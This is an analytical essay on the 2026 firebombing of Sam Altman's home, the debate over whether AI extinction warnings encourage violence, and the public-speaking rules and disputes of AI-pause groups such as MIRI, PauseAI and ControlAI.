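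He had also used PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had no role in PauseAI, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had thought one ambiguous and warned him about it. According to The Decoder, he wrote in early December that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator told him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

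State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that can include a firebomb under federal law. In June, police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have been an accomplice because she had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

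The public defender, Diamond Ward, says her client was suffering from acute psychosis. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), a court heard on 8 July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial.

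### The gunfire of 12 April

Two days after the firebombing, two people in a car stopped near Altman's property and fired a shot from the passenger window, according to a San Francisco Standard report cited by Fox News (2026). Police arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old and seized three guns from a home. They booked both suspects for negligent discharge, which involves firing a gun recklessly and doesn't require intent to hit anyone. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) gives no motive and does not mention Altman.

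*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (ABC News, 2026) reported that police said shots had hit the house, but that it was unclear whether anyone had aimed at it. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman. Some coverage still treated the firebombing and the gunfire as a pattern. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the home had been "attacked twice in three days", though it noted that the target in the second incident was unclear. No public evidence connects the gunfire with fear of AI, so only the firebombing is relevant to whether warnings of extinction encourage violence.

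### The charge against the people who give the warnings

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote two days after the firebombing that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. He also called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, linked it to the doomers' "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", and said that expressing such ideas publicly has consequences. Wright (2026) quotes both men in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, as well as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism. She read some of Moreno-Gama's Discord posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped his long radicalisation.

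Krishnan's charge that violence follows logically from the warning needs three premises:

1. If companies keep building more powerful AI, everyone will die.
2. It is right to kill someone if this helps to save everyone.
3. Killing the head of an AI company would help to save everyone.

People who warn of extinction usually claim only that the danger is real, not that violence to prevent it would be justified or would work. But a critic can say that a frightened listener will easily supply the other two claims. Most people accept some killing in self-defence or in war, and someone who thinks the world is about to end may not stop to ask whether an attack would work. On this view, a person who tells millions of people that they are about to die should expect a few of them to wrongly conclude that they should use violence.

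Lehane's claim about consequences, by contrast, is about what causes people to act. A warning may lead listeners to violence even if it gives them no good reason for it. Showing that the argument is invalid therefore answers Krishnan but not Lehane.

Neither claim is incitement in the legal sense. Since a 1969 Supreme Court ruling, speech has counted as incitement under American law only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawbreaking and it is likely to do so. A book that asks governments for a treaty clearly does not meet this test.

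### Why the violent conclusion doesn't follow

PauseAI rejected the second premise. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, an essay published after the attack, the group called violence morally wrong and said it opposed personal attacks because they were unethical, not because they were bad tactics. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the firebombing "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Yudkowsky, of MIRI, had already distinguished lawful from unlawful force in 2023, when readers accused him of calling for violence.

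The third premise conflicts with the extinction argument. Krishnan gave the book's title as "If we build it everyone dies", but the title is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book argues that the danger comes from whoever builds superintelligence. An attack on one executive would leave OpenAI's engineers and all its competitors free to carry on. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt for the same reason. A commenter on PauseAI's essay also wrote that violence would not solve the problem of the race.

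In his document, Moreno-Gama hoped others would follow his example, so he might have answered that many attacks could stop the race even if one can't. But a campaign of violence would probably make companies more secretive and lead governments to treat everyone who wants a shutdown as a security threat, and people who want a treaty need those governments to negotiate and enforce it.

PauseAI's moral objection is a firmer reason to oppose violence than the forecast that it will fail. Someone who opposes violence only because it fails could change their mind after a single attack that seemed to succeed. A person looking for a justification might also cite the 2022 experiments on radical flanks, in which destructive protest slightly increased support for moderate groups. They might ignore that the protests were imaginary and stopped far short of attempted murder.

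Giving a lower estimate of the risk does little to block the argument for violence. A person who simply multiplies probabilities by lives would count a 1 per cent chance of extinction as 80 million expected deaths, which is enough to make almost any act look worthwhile. A refusal to murder, together with the fact that murder would not reduce the risk, does block the argument.

A warning can also be true even if somebody misuses it. If a chemist finds lead in a town's water and an angry resident burns down the factory responsible, the water still contains lead. The chemist might have reason to phrase the next warning differently, but not to say that the water is clean.

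Other critics pointed out that AI executives had given the same warnings. Altman once said that getting AI wrong could mean "lights out for all of us". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argued that executives had given these warnings partly as a sales tactic and were now telling everybody else to calm down. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the warnings are harmless, and if they do encourage violence, Altman's may have contributed too.

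### What one case can show about cause

Wright thinks speakers are not morally responsible for a listener's crime if they neither supported it nor meant to encourage it. He still thinks it is legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, because a conscientious speaker could use the answer to do less harm.

If Moreno-Gama wrote what prosecutors and journalists attribute to him, his writings are good evidence that he feared extinction and connected that fear with attacking Altman. They are much weaker evidence about who or what gave him the idea. Villalobos names no book, speaker or organisation that influenced him. According to Weiss-Blatt, Moreno-Gama's Discord name was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war in the *Dune* novels in which humans destroy thinking machines. His posts on PauseAI's server don't show that he got the idea there, because people who are already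 afraid of AI are the most likely to join.

Altman at first connected the attack with a critical profile of him that the New Yorker had published a few days earlier. He called the article "incendiary", though he later withdrew the word. The article may have affected when Moreno-Gama acted, but it can't have created his hostility to AI, because his message about acting dates from December and the posts from January to March.

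The warnings may have played a role in the attack on Sam Altman even if the attacker was psychotic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins says the man tried to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI, while his lawyer blames his illness. Both could be right. He may have chosen Altman out of a fear that millions of people hold peacefully, and acted on it violently because he was ill. Without the warnings, he might have attacked someone else or nobody.

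People also commit violence over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Earlier in April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. The count covers only threats and harassment against local officials, so it doesn't show that anger about data centres is more dangerous than fear of extinction. But the Indianapolis shooting suggests that toning down warnings of extinction would not end violence over AI.

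Wright suggested another cause, the belief that ordinary politics is closed to people worried about AI. He pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that fights AI regulation and has received $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He admitted he was speculating, but saw no reason to give this belief less weight than Yudkowsky's arguments. "A Eulogy for Man" gives his theory some support. It says the choice to build AI "has already been made for us", and then asks whether people should just lie back and let it happen. The passage combines fear of extinction with a sense of having no say, so a reader can't tell which mattered more.

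One attack is also too little evidence to estimate the size of the risk. If the firebombing was the only attack by someone who feared extinction in the three years after the TIME op-ed, and such attacks happen at random at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from less than one attack a century to almost two a year. Even a precise rate would not show how many attacks the warnings had caused. To find that out, researchers would need to compare people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had not, and by 2026 nearly all Americans who followed the news had heard them.

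A trial could reveal what Moreno-Gama read, whom he talked to and when he became ill. But prosecutors have to prove that he intended to kill, not why, so they may have little reason to present such evidence. If police established that the woman who phoned the hotel was an accomplice, this would undermine the assumption of many people on both sides that he acted alone.

### Softer claims, clearer limits or active prevention

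After the attack, the most prominent calls for softer language came from outside the safety community. Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Altman said fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Inside the field, Amodei had asked in January that warnings avoid quasi-religious language, though he was worried about a political backlash rather than violence.

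People who think extinction is likely can't honestly give a much lower estimate, and others would keep giving high ones even if they did. But they can reject Geoffrey Miller's advice to call people who work at AI companies evil. After a man carried a list of executives' names and addresses to OpenAI's door, that advice looks much more dangerous than an honest estimate of the risk. Critics could still name executives when objecting to particular decisions, since the people who run these companies are accountable for what they do.

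PauseAI repeated its warnings about AI while explicitly rejecting violence. It also offers what it calls a vision of hope, and says that a pause is "entirely achievable". Hope could help prevent violence if despair contributes to it, but not everyone in the field can honestly offer it. MIRI's leaders thought their own plan was very unlikely to save humanity, though they could still truthfully say that violence would make its chances worse.

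Explicit limits also help only if audiences notice them. Some of the op-ed's sympathetic readers missed its distinction between conventional and nuclear attacks, and a person in a psychotic state may be even less likely to notice a disclaimer, so there is reason to do more than add one.

PauseAI argued that peaceful groups already prevent violence by giving frightened people something constructive to do. Without such groups, it said, desperate individuals would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but the firebombing offers little support for it. Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's community for two years, and a moderator did urge restraint. But he sent only 34 messages in that time, little more than one a month, and never went to an event where someone might have got to know him. Nobody can count the people PauseAI has steered away from violence, because they don't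 appear in police reports.

Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He didn't think it was appropriate to blame the safety community for the attack, but he wanted the field to do more to prevent radicalisation. He said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so prevention "needs to be an active, ongoing effort".

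In November 2025, a colleague of several activists disappeared from his home in Oakland. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, an EA Forum post, the activists publicly warned that he might be a danger to himself or others and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. They said they knew of no specific threat. They also told him that they cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not done anything he couldn't come back from. A message like that gives a person in crisis a reason to get in touch, though a public warning could also make him feel more isolated.

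Prevention is harder when the only sign is an ambiguous message. "It's time to actually act" could easily come from someone planning to join a march. Suppose one of a server's 10,000 members is dangerous, and moderators would spot that person 90 per cent of the time but wrongly suspect 1 per cent of everyone else. They would flag about 100 harmless people and probably the dangerous one. Reporting everyone they flagged to the police would be unfair and would probably drive worried people away from the groups most likely to calm them down. A private conversation would do much less harm, so moderators could offer one to everyone they flag and call the police only if they learn of a threat, a target or a weapon.

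## The rules advocacy groups set for speaking in public

Several groups that want to halt AI development have published instructions for their own speakers. The groups agree that speakers shouldn't hide how worried they are, but disagree about how certain to sound and whether to condemn the people who build AI.

### MIRI's case against opening with a compromise

MIRI published its communications strategy in May 2024. MIRI wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and believed that nothing less would stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. It thought that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, so it wanted the shutdown to last only until people learned how to build it safely.

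Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window and not waste credibility by seeming weird. She rejected this advice partly because politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI expected those concessions to weaken a law meant to prevent extinction until it no longer did. MIRI thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children".

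This argument assumes that a partial safeguard is worth very little. Someone who thinks each modest law reduces the risk a bit, or makes the next law easier to pass, has good reason to compromise. Christiano supported responsible scaling policies partly because he expected them to make regulation easier.

PauseAI US also asks for more than most politicians will accept, but for a different reason. It wants a treaty, but tells donors that most of its benefit will probably come from moving the Overton window and making moderate measures more feasible. If its demand for a pause helped a modest safety law pass, PauseAI US would count that as a success, though MIRI might consider the same law nearly worthless. MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

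Duleba also argued that audiences are tired of ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Duleba added that somebody needed to speak candidly, because many other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach even though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. That last argument was somewhat weaker by autumn 2026, because Sanders and Coxon had also spoken bluntly.

Alongside the shutdown, MIRI made one smaller request, for the "off switch" that would let governments order a halt later, and it said openly in its strategy that it wanted both. It accepted that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it to meetings for a while. It did not discuss whether they might also stop inviting other safety groups, which is what its critics fear most.

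The strategy also ruled out organising protests, though some MIRI staff attend them. MIRI would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most dangerous ones, it would be too late. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time was already stretched and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

One reader of MIRI's post on LessWrong appreciated its honesty but rejected its conclusion. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent without a global pause. The reader put it below 20 per cent and thought MIRI's informal arguments were too weak to justify shutting down a whole field.

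### MIRI's first year of blunt communication

Mitchell Howe, one of three people MIRI hired for its communications team in 2024, described how the plan went in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. All of MIRI's staff agreed on the danger and on the need for a global halt, but Howe was surprised by how much they disagreed about audiences. Senior staff had spent years arguing with clever sceptics and knew where such people tend to go wrong. The new writers were experienced in explaining difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

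By spring 2024, Duleba thought this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. The team discussed it at a retreat, tried services that test messages quickly, and interviewed people with varying knowledge of AI. MIRI's new website still missed its launch dates, partly because of problems with web developers but mainly because it was hard to write text that was both approachable and precise. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published, and demand for interviews was lower than in 2023. For 2025, the team planned to err toward publishing sooner and accept some awkwardness.

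MIRI had agreed to be blunt but still had plenty to argue about, such as which part of its view to explain first, and to whom. Howe's recap lists hires, interviews and conferences but doesn't report whether any official changed their mind, so it can't show whether refusing to compromise worked. In 2024 MIRI was also considering a short book for general audiences. Its leaders published one in September 2025, and the reactions of possible endorsers were better evidence of whether the approach worked, though not of how lawmakers would vote.

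### What PauseAI's speakers must be able to explain

PauseAI relies heavily on volunteers, many of them new to campaigning, so it gives more detailed instructions. In its playbook for spokespeople, PauseAI lists claims that every representative must be able to explain in plain language to anyone, "from a journalist to a neighbour":

1. Powerful AI already exists and is changing society.
2. It is improving fast, and nobody has found a ceiling.
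3. People may have less than a decade to act.
4. Nobody knows how to make it safe.

Under the playbook, speakers should begin with things their listeners have already seen, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service workers, rather than with science fiction. When they say AI is improving fast, they should point to the AI companies' own forecasts. The playbook draws on PauseAI's *Core Positions*, a set of claims that every chapter must adopt, including that AI is not just a speculative bubble.

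PauseAI and MIRI differ most over certainty. MIRI wants politicians to understand that misaligned superintelligence *will* kill everyone. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells speakers not to say that AI will take over or that AGI will arrive in a given number of years, because nobody can predict the future. It tells them to say instead that there is a significant chance of things going wrong soon, and that this is reason enough to act. This wording also protects PauseAI if disaster doesn't come by a particular date.

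PauseAI prefers to quote experts instead of offering its own estimate. In its press release for the London march of February 2026, PauseAI (2026) quoted Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. Its American branch, PauseAI US, says on its volunteering-site profile that surveys of thousands of AI researchers estimate a 1 in 6 chance. If that figure is an average, it may be far from what a typical researcher thinks. For example, if five researchers say 2 per cent and a sixth says 90, the average is about 1 in 6.

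PauseAI also bans what it calls "tactical self-censorship". It says some AI governance groups hide how worried they are, or don't push for the policies they think necessary, because they fear losing credibility. PauseAI thinks that if every group did this, nobody would be left to tell the truth. Its values page says that it doesn't sugarcoat its message. The page also says that members must be "extra careful to not look crazy" and should mention that many of them have technical backgrounds. These instructions are compatible if not sugarcoating applies to what members say and not looking crazy applies to how they say it. Soares made a similar distinction in his essay on courage.

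PauseAI's instruction to make individuals feel responsible looks riskier after the firebombing of April 2026. PauseAI tells them that there are no adults in the room and "You need to be the one to do this." It was trying to recruit volunteers, and its next instruction is to inspire hope. But someone already close to despair could read the quoted sentence differently, so it would be safer next to an explicit limit, such as the pledge of nonviolence that PauseAI asks marchers to make in its protest code. PauseAI justifies the pledge there by saying that violence is the quickest way to undermine the message, a tactical reason that is weaker than the moral one it gave after the attack.

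### Whom PauseAI leaves alone

PauseAI wants to reach ordinary people, students, journalists, politicians and unions. It tells members not to spend time on groups that strongly disagree, such as effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want AI to develop as fast as possible. It also considers spending much time on "AI geeks" ineffective, since they have probably heard the arguments already.

MIRI, by contrast, seeks out very technical people because it wants someone to hold its arguments to a high standard. PauseAI's choice makes sense for a group that needs many members, but those members may be slower to learn about errors that a specialist would notice at once.

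PauseAI asks members to treat the opponents they meet with respect, and its protesters promise not to use offensive language or make derogatory remarks. A separate code for all its events and online spaces tells people to "critique ideas, not people" and forbids name-calling, with penalties from a friendly reminder to a permanent ban. The distinction between the two isn't always obvious. A critic on the EA Forum complained about a protest video in which marchers chanted "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" The word could describe what the head of Google DeepMind is doing or what kind of person he is.

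PauseAI has also tried to control who speaks for it. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe a federation of more than 15 national groups, each using the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and important requests go to PauseAI's communications director. PauseAI's charter requires new local groups to get approval before using the organisation's resources.

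da Rui and Fournes worry that the movement will drift into general hostility to AI. Under their post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The two authors also say that the pause is a means of preventing catastrophe and that they would support a better one if it appeared. They ask for a pause in public because they think a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

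### The break with PauseAI US

In 2026 PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the leaders of PauseAI US, a separate organisation founded by Holly Elmore. LessWrong members quoted and debated its reasons in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI wrote, "We do not make humans the problem". It was willing to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence.

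Elmore, by contrast, wrote in a post that it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. "This is not something we can be nice about," she added. One commenter quoted the post with approval. Elmore had also argued in a blog post for "Nuremberg trials" of AI developers.

According to one commenter's summary, Elmore thinks there is an emergency, that people can easily ignore polite criticism, that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public condemnation brings in donations and recruits. The commenter wasn't convinced, and doubted that similar tactics had worked well for animal advocates. A supporter replied that people often don't allow themselves a thought until they see someone else express it. The supporter had become more willing to judge AI developers in public after watching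 Elmore go further.

Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties", but that he did not endorse all of its reasoning. Several people who disliked Elmore's approach also thought PauseAI's rule was a mistake. They argued that the public needs to judge the character of people who may control a dangerous technology, and called it absurd to treat such judgements as a kind of violence.

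One commenter suggested a better rule, under which organisations would state only facts that anyone can check, such as a company weakening a written promise. Individuals could still say in their own name that they don't trust its chief executive. Thousands of members may repeat an organisation's judgement of someone's motives, which they can't check as they could a broken promise.

The argument about trials resembled the one about airstrikes in 2023. One commenter called criminal trials the lawful alternative to violence and wanted courts to apply existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment. Critics answered that the Nuremberg trials are famous for punishing acts that no law had clearly forbidden, and for executions. They also thought that threatening everyone at the AI companies with prosecution would leave them no dignified way to change sides. This matters in practice to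 campaigners because some of the most effective warnings of 2026 came from Anthropic's own staff.

Money may also have influenced PauseAI's rules. A commenter in the thread said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor to AI safety groups, would not pay for advocacy or for anything resembling a call for violence, reportedly including jokes by fictional characters. The commenter thought this had made PauseAI overcautious. That is speculation, but PauseAI had only enough money to last until October 2026. In a roundup published that November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argued that grassroots groups are badly underfunded and that scarcity can stop them from acting.

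### ControlAI and Stop AI

ControlAI's practice is closest to what Soares recommends. Its staff describe the extinction risk plainly to lawmakers, but in private meetings and without protests or personal attacks. Da Rui and Fournes call ControlAI a "Reformer", one of four roles in the activist Bill Moyer's theory of social movements. Reformers work inside institutions, Citizens make a concern seem normal, Change Agents organise the public, and Rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. They also class MIRI as a Reformer and PauseAI as a Change Agent. The groups also cooperate, and PauseAI's British chapter planned a London launch party with ControlAI for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

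Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience, is closer to the activist role that Moyer calls the Rebel. *Overview AI safety outreach grassroots orgs*, a guide on LessWrong, calls it "the spicy end of this spectrum". People will draw conclusions from Stop AI's tactics whatever its speakers say, and those tactics could easily affect how people see PauseAI.

After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) covered both organisations under a headline calling them "anti-AI groups". PauseAI says it is not against AI, and it bans AI-generated images in its publicity partly because opponents could call it hypocritical for using them. PauseAI could set rules for its own members, but it could not control which groups the press mentioned alongside it.

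The table compares the four groups whose messages are best documented. The last column includes leaders' conduct as well as written rules.

| Group | Stated probability of extinction | Remedy | Tone | Criticism of others in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | No figure in its strategy, but misaligned superintelligence "will kill everyone" | Worldwide shutdown, with an off switch in the meantime | Blunt and certain | Says many other groups water down their message in public |
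| PauseAI | Quotes experts, such as Russell's 10 to 50 per cent | Global pause by treaty until AI is safe and under democratic control | Plain, emotional and hopeful, with stress on uncertainty | Criticises actions but not character, and refuses allies it expects to foster violence |
| PauseAI US | Cites surveys that give 1 in 6 | Treaty against building more powerful AI until it is safe | Confrontational in its founder's posts | Founder says it is wrong to work for AI companies or defend them |
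| ControlAI | Warns plainly of extinction | Worldwide prohibition on superintelligence | Blunt about the danger, mostly in private meetings | American director, Leahy, accused colleagues of lying in 2023 |

PauseAI's advice on allies is the most generous. Its *Growth strategy* tells members to look for common ground with other groups and not to push away those that share only some of PauseAI's ideas.

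### Statements written for many signatures

People who write a joint statement, unlike a single group's speakers, need wording that people who disagree about almost everything else will still sign.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. It contained no specific remedy, probability or date, and no explanation of how AI might kill anyone. So both someone who wanted a shutdown and the head of an AI company who wanted more safety research could sign it.

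The omissions made it easier to use a word as frightening as "extinction." Altman signed a sentence about extinction, though he hadn't mentioned it when senators pressed him about his worst fear that month.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The demand itself did not mention extinction, so people could sign because they feared for their jobs, their freedom or their religious values. It also didn't specify how governments would enforce the ban or which training runs they would have to stop. The signatories ranged from AI scientists to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But the company heads who had signed the 2023 statement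 were not among the first signatories, which suggests how much support a statement can lose by proposing a remedy.

Adding a clause to a statement can only reduce the number of people who agree with all of it. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 researchers would call preventing extinction from AI a global priority. Of those, 300 would also ban superintelligence, and 90 of the 300 also think extinction is more likely than not. A politician who sees 700 names on the mildest version can't tell which signatories are the 90, and may assume all 700 would be satisfied with very little.

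Leaving views out of a joint statement is easier to defend than the kind of omission Leahy and Gabe complained about, because most readers know that a joint statement contains only what everyone could accept, and each signatory can say more elsewhere. The omission becomes misleading if a signatory later cites the statement as proof of having told the public everything.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, took the broad approach further. Its theme is keeping humans in charge of AI, and its endorsers include PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. PauseAI's rule against partisan politics makes such alliances easier because members don't have to agree about anything except AI.

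A joint statement can also serve as a rule for members. In *Memo*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) proposed a group called Firebell, which people would join by endorsing a statement that calls AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. They would then "make noise" by telling friends, writing to politicians or ringing actual bells. Grace expected a single simple statement to limit drift in the group's message and make it easier to police. Members would not have to agree on what governments should do about the danger.

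### The protest about OpenAI and the Pentagon

A rule against hiding bad news doesn't prevent campaigners from exaggerating it. Elmore was accused of doing so after a protest against OpenAI in February 2024.

On 10 January that year, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from the usage policy for its public products. A week later, TIME reported that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. The protest's organisers told people about both events and demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and accept no military clients.

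Mikhail Samin argued on the EA Forum that the announcement and press release were deceptive about OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, and was discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people. Neither document mentioned this work, so people could easily conclude that OpenAI was helping the Pentagon to fight. Samin said that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because of the Pentagon claim and might have stayed away if they had known the details. A housemate who learned the details no longer wanted to go.

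The organisers had also written at first that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission, but they corrected this before the protest. Samin thought the correction missed the main problem, and said he had warned Elmore in late January that readers without context might misunderstand the reference to the Pentagon.

Elmore replied that she hadn't expected people to assume the work involved combat or weapons. She said she had thought about the issue so much that she was probably out of touch with how a newcomer would read the announcement, and that her proofreaders knew the subject too well to notice the problem. In other messages, she had mentioned that OpenAI still banned weapons work and asked how anyone could know the next change wouldn't allow it. She felt "chagrined at having miscommunicated" but objected to the suggestion that she had deliberately misled people.

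Samin answered that he was criticising the whole community, which had known the truth and still put out a misleading message. But he also said he couldn't rule out that the organisers had understood the problem and gone ahead anyway. Other members thought these two positions conflicted, because most people take "deceptive" to imply intent. One suggested "misleading" instead. That word fits the evidence better, since the announcement left out facts that would have changed many readers' minds, but nobody could show what Elmore had intended.

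PauseAI's rules only partly cover the case. The mistake about the charter would break its rule against spreading false information. Calling the Pentagon a client was true, but it would probably break the ban on promoting "vague or unverified information", because its vagueness misled people. The promise not to sugarcoat the message would not have helped, since it only forbids making things sound better than they are. The protest code contains no pledge about accuracy, but it asks marchers to avoid statements that could damage the movement's reputation, which might have discouraged someone from complaining about the announcement in public. PauseAI may have adopted some of these rules after the protest.

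The stricter definition of lying that Leahy and Gabe used against moderates would also apply here, because it doesn't depend on intent and Samin's warning had made the misunderstanding predictable. Campaigners who accept that definition for moderates' omissions have to accept it in this case too.

Samin proposed a test: people should become more willing to join a protest as they learn more about its subject. Organisers could easily apply this before printing a flyer by showing it to a few people who know nothing about the issue, asking what they think the company is doing, and then telling them the rest of the facts. If those people no longer want to come, the organisers need to change the flyer.
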